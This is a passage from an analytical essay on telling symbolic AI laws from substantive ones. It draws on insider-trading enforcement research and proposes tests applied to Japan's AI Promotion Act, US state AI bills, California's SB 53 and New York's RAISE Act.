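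An inspector who asks for the audit report and checks the software version would find the first problem but miss the second, because the employer has done everything on the list. To find the second, the inspector would have to track selection rates from year to year and ask what the employer did after a bad result.

Stricter enforcement can replace one kind of decoupling, in which employers ignore the law, with another, in which they comply but the law doesn't achieve its purpose. If a regulator starts to fine employers for missing audits, they may buy the cheapest audit available. Compliance would then rise, but no applicant's chances would improve. New York City's Local Law 144 is vulnerable to this because it sets no minimum audit result.

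### Insider trading and the first prosecution

The clearest test of whether passing a law is enough comes from laws against insider trading, which is buying or selling a company's shares on the basis of confidential information. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that of the 103 countries with stock markets, 87 had such laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 countries had these laws and 9 had enforced them.

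Bhattacharya and Daouk then examined the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding shares. Investors demand more when they expect insiders to cheat them. After controlling for other influences, they found that the cost of equity did not change when a country introduced an insider trading law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution under it.

The design has three advantages. Enactment and first use are often years apart, so researchers can separate their effects. Many countries took each step at different times, so a single world event is less likely to explain the result. Investors with money at stake determine the outcome, so a regulator cannot improve it by publishing a flattering report.

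It also has a weakness, because a government that begins to prosecute insiders may be improving its courts and police at the same time, and investors may be responding to that. Bhattacharya and Daouk's 2009 paper, *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, addressed this by jointly estimating the causes and effects of enactment and enforcement, using monthly share returns from 55 countries. Countries were more likely to pass and enforce these laws as law and order improved, but enforced laws were still associated with a lower cost of equity.

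The 2009 paper also found that the cost of equity *rose* in emerging markets when a country passed an insider trading law and did not enforce it. There was no significant rise in developed countries. Without a law, many insiders trade on scraps of information and compete away one another's profits. When a law is passed but not enforced, the scrupulous insiders stop trading. The others then face less competition and have more to gain from obtaining better information, so ordinary investors lose more.

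Bhattacharya and Daouk expect this only under two conditions: the banned conduct must harm others while protecting whoever does it from others who do the same, and some people must obey even without enforcement. Pollution fails the first condition because polluting doesn't protect a company from other polluters. Skipping safety tests in a race to release AI models might meet it, since a developer that tests carefully risks losing customers to one that doesn't. An unenforced testing law could then slow down only the careful developers, though nobody has tested this prediction.

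Their comparison of two countries shows that a precise law is not necessarily enforced. Pakistan's ban on insider trading was unambiguous, but the country had not enforced it by the end of 1998. The United States was the first country to enforce an insider trading law, although its rule prohibits fraud and deceit in broad terms and does not contain the words "insider trading".

A law's wording may still matter, since *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* found that stricter laws generally went with more accurate share prices and easier trading. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. According to *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, which covers 48 countries, enforcing a law for the first time made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets.

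An equivalent study of AI laws would need an outcome that people outside the regulator can measure. For a law on hiring software, researchers could send employers matched pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. They would send them before the law takes effect, after it takes effect but before the first penalty, and after that penalty. If the gap in interview invitations narrowed only after the penalty, enforcement would be the most likely cause. For other AI laws, researchers could use the price of liability insurance in place of the cost of equity, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk.

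Comparing developers' conduct across jurisdictions is not yet a good way to tell a symbolic law from a substantive one, because too few jurisdictions have comparable AI laws. Large developers also sell the same model everywhere, so a first fine in the EU could change their conduct in California and make the two places hard to compare.

### Five tests

Researchers can look for the following signs in the meantime. The first three are available soon after a law passes, and the last two may take years.

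| Test | What a symbolic law would show | What a substantive law would show |
|---|---|---|
| New duties | The law restates existing practice or requires nothing of anyone | At least some of those covered have to act differently |
| Budget and staff | Nobody has the money or time to apply it | An authority has funded posts and has filled them |
| Sanctions against gains | Breaking the law pays, even after allowing for penalties | Breaking the law costs more than it brings in |
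| First enforcement | Known breaches bring no response | An authority has made someone correct a breach or pay for it |
| Changed conduct | Conduct stays the same, or changes equally in places without the law | Conduct changes after the law and more than elsewhere |

The sanctions test compares the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the law, a comparison that indices of formal powers usually leave out. Suppose that reporting an incident honestly would cost a developer $5 million in lost sales. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make reporting worthwhile even if discovery were certain. In the EU, a company with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of about $300 million, so even a 2 percent chance of the full fine would outweigh the lost sales. Damage to a company's reputation can change this calculation in either direction.

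No single test is decisive. A law might have no enforcement record because everybody obeys it, and a regulator can choose an easy first case against a small company. Changed conduct is the most direct evidence, and a published policy is weak evidence of it. The legal sociologist Griffiths argues that a law's effect depends on whether people follow the rule on the "shop floor" of social life, which for AI law means among engineers, recruiters and product managers.

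### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's Act fails the sanctions test because officials cannot fine private companies under it. But most of its duties fall on the government, which has carried out some of them. The Act sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Its main aim is to promote AI, so its success depends largely on investment and adoption. The lack of fines is not enough to make the Act symbolic, because restraining companies is only part of its purpose.

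It is harder to say whether Japan's law also protects people from harmful AI. The law places few firm duties on companies, and the outcome depends on how they respond to official requests. In January 2026, the Japanese government asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X had just announced restrictions, and officials in several other countries were also pressing it, so the change is weak evidence that Japanese guidance influences companies.

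Better evidence would be a public list of officials' requests and what each company did in response, especially where no foreign regulator was involved. If Japanese companies do treat guidance as an order, as an expert told Schwab and colleagues, the list would show many corrections and no fines.

### American state laws on AI

Headlines about a thousand state AI bills exaggerate how much regulation there is. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) uses a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21 percent, by August. Some of the bills only set up a task force or allocate money. A separate tracker that includes only bills that apply generally to private organisations listed 56, of which 6 had passed.

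Dividing 6 by 219 suggests that fewer than 3 percent of the new laws regulate companies, but the share that impose duties is higher. The tracker leaves out laws for one sector, such as health care, and laws on how the government itself uses AI, and many of these contain real duties. Nobody appears to have read all 219 laws and counted the ones that impose duties. Winters and Weiland wrote for a consumer group that opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, so they had a reason to stress how few substantive laws there were. But they also cite Dean Ball, a White House technology official under President Trump, who put the number of substantive bills at a few dozen.

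A law that only defines a term usually fails the new-duties test. In 2023, for example, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a "person". No company had to change anything, although the definition might matter in a future lawsuit.

A legislature can set up a study group to look busy or because it needs information. The difference shows when the report is due. A group that has staff, reports on time and leads to a bill has done what it was created to do, even though no company had to act. In 2023 Texas created a council to study how state agencies used AI. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who co-chaired it, went on to write the 2025 Act that bans certain intentional harms. He might have written the Act without the council, but one would expect this sequence from a useful study group.

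### Do frontier transparency laws only restate what developers did?

Critics of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act argue that the laws mainly write down what the leading developers were already doing. The developers' own statements partly support this. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Supporters could present the same law both as a reform and as a description of existing good practice, as in Norway in 1948.

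Not every developer kept to those practices. xAI did not publish a safety report when it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. The two laws also contain duties that had no real voluntary equivalent, such as reporting critical incidents to the state. So for a developer that already published a framework, the laws change little about publication but more about incident reporting.

Fernández Blanco's account of obedience helps explain why a law that restates existing practice can still matter. Her example is a restaurant owner who knows the law bans smoking indoors. On most days she refrains because she doesn't want to bother her staff and customers. Occasionally the temptation is so strong that only the ban stops her. Someone who watched her on an ordinary day would conclude that the law made no difference.

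A developer faces a similar temptation when a rival is about to release a better model and a safety test is running late. Under SB 53, large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and face a penalty if they don't. In an early dispute over this requirement, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

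Before SB 53, that argument would have been only about OpenAI's reputation, but now the attorney general can take it to court. A law of this kind can hold a company to its promises without making them stronger, because the developer writes the framework. The developer can choose vague wording, and it can revise the text if it publishes the change and a justification.

New York does slightly better on the budget test because its charge on large developers makes its office less dependent on the state budget. Both states' maximum fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies their laws cover, so both do poorly on the sanctions test unless publicity or lost contracts make a breach more damaging.

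### The case for symbolic law

Some legal theorists think laws can work well without much coercion. *How Law Matters* (Schwitters, 2016) describes the theory of "communicative legislation" developed by the Dutch scholars Bart van Klink and Willem Witteveen. They propose that legislators write general clauses and leave citizens, experts and the people affected to work out the details together. They expect participants to find the resulting rules more convincing and obey them more willingly. The approach seems well suited to technology, where legislators often lack the knowledge to write detailed rules.

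Schwitters sympathises with the aim but doubts that persuasion alone is enough. A legislature's arguments carry more weight than anybody else's because it has formal authority and can resort to force. He also describes how a law can influence people without fear of punishment or real conviction. A clear law shows people what is expected, and those who only half agree with it may comply. Other citizens then help to enforce it by objecting to people who don't comply.

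These effects depend on clear rules and visible conduct. Anyone in a restaurant can see a lit cigarette. A user can likewise notice whether a chatbot has identified itself as a machine, so a duty to disclose could spread through public expectation. The case for leaving out sanctions is much weaker when the people affected can't see a violation. A job applicant can't see how much weight an employer gives to a software score, and nobody outside a laboratory can see that a safety test was skipped.

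Defenders can also argue that a modest law makes voluntary promises enforceable, as SB 53 does, or prepares the way for a stronger law, for which the ozone agreements are the best precedent. All these benefits may take time to appear, so they are easy to claim for any weak law. But each should leave evidence that a law that only reassures people would not.

| Claimed benefit | Evidence for it | Evidence of reassurance |
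|---|---|---|
| The law shifts norms | Companies that face no penalty change their conduct, and customers or employees object to those that don't | Companies cite the law in publicity but work as before |
| It makes promises enforceable | A developer delays a release to keep a promise, or an authority makes it correct a breach | Developers rewrite their promises whenever these become inconvenient |
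| It prepares stronger law | Legislators use the information it produces to write firmer duties | Opponents cite the existing law as a reason to do nothing more |

Researchers should write down these predictions, with dates, before they look at the results. Otherwise supporters can always say the benefits are still to come, and critics can dismiss any improvement as something companies would have done anyway.

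New York offers an early test of this distinction. The state's first summary of incident reports is due in January 2028, six months before the deadline for minimum safety standards in the pending bill to amend the RAISE Act. If legislators use those reports to decide what the standards should contain, the Act will have prepared the way for a stronger law. If interest in the bill fades because people believe the existing law has dealt with the problem, Murray Edelman's theory will fit better.
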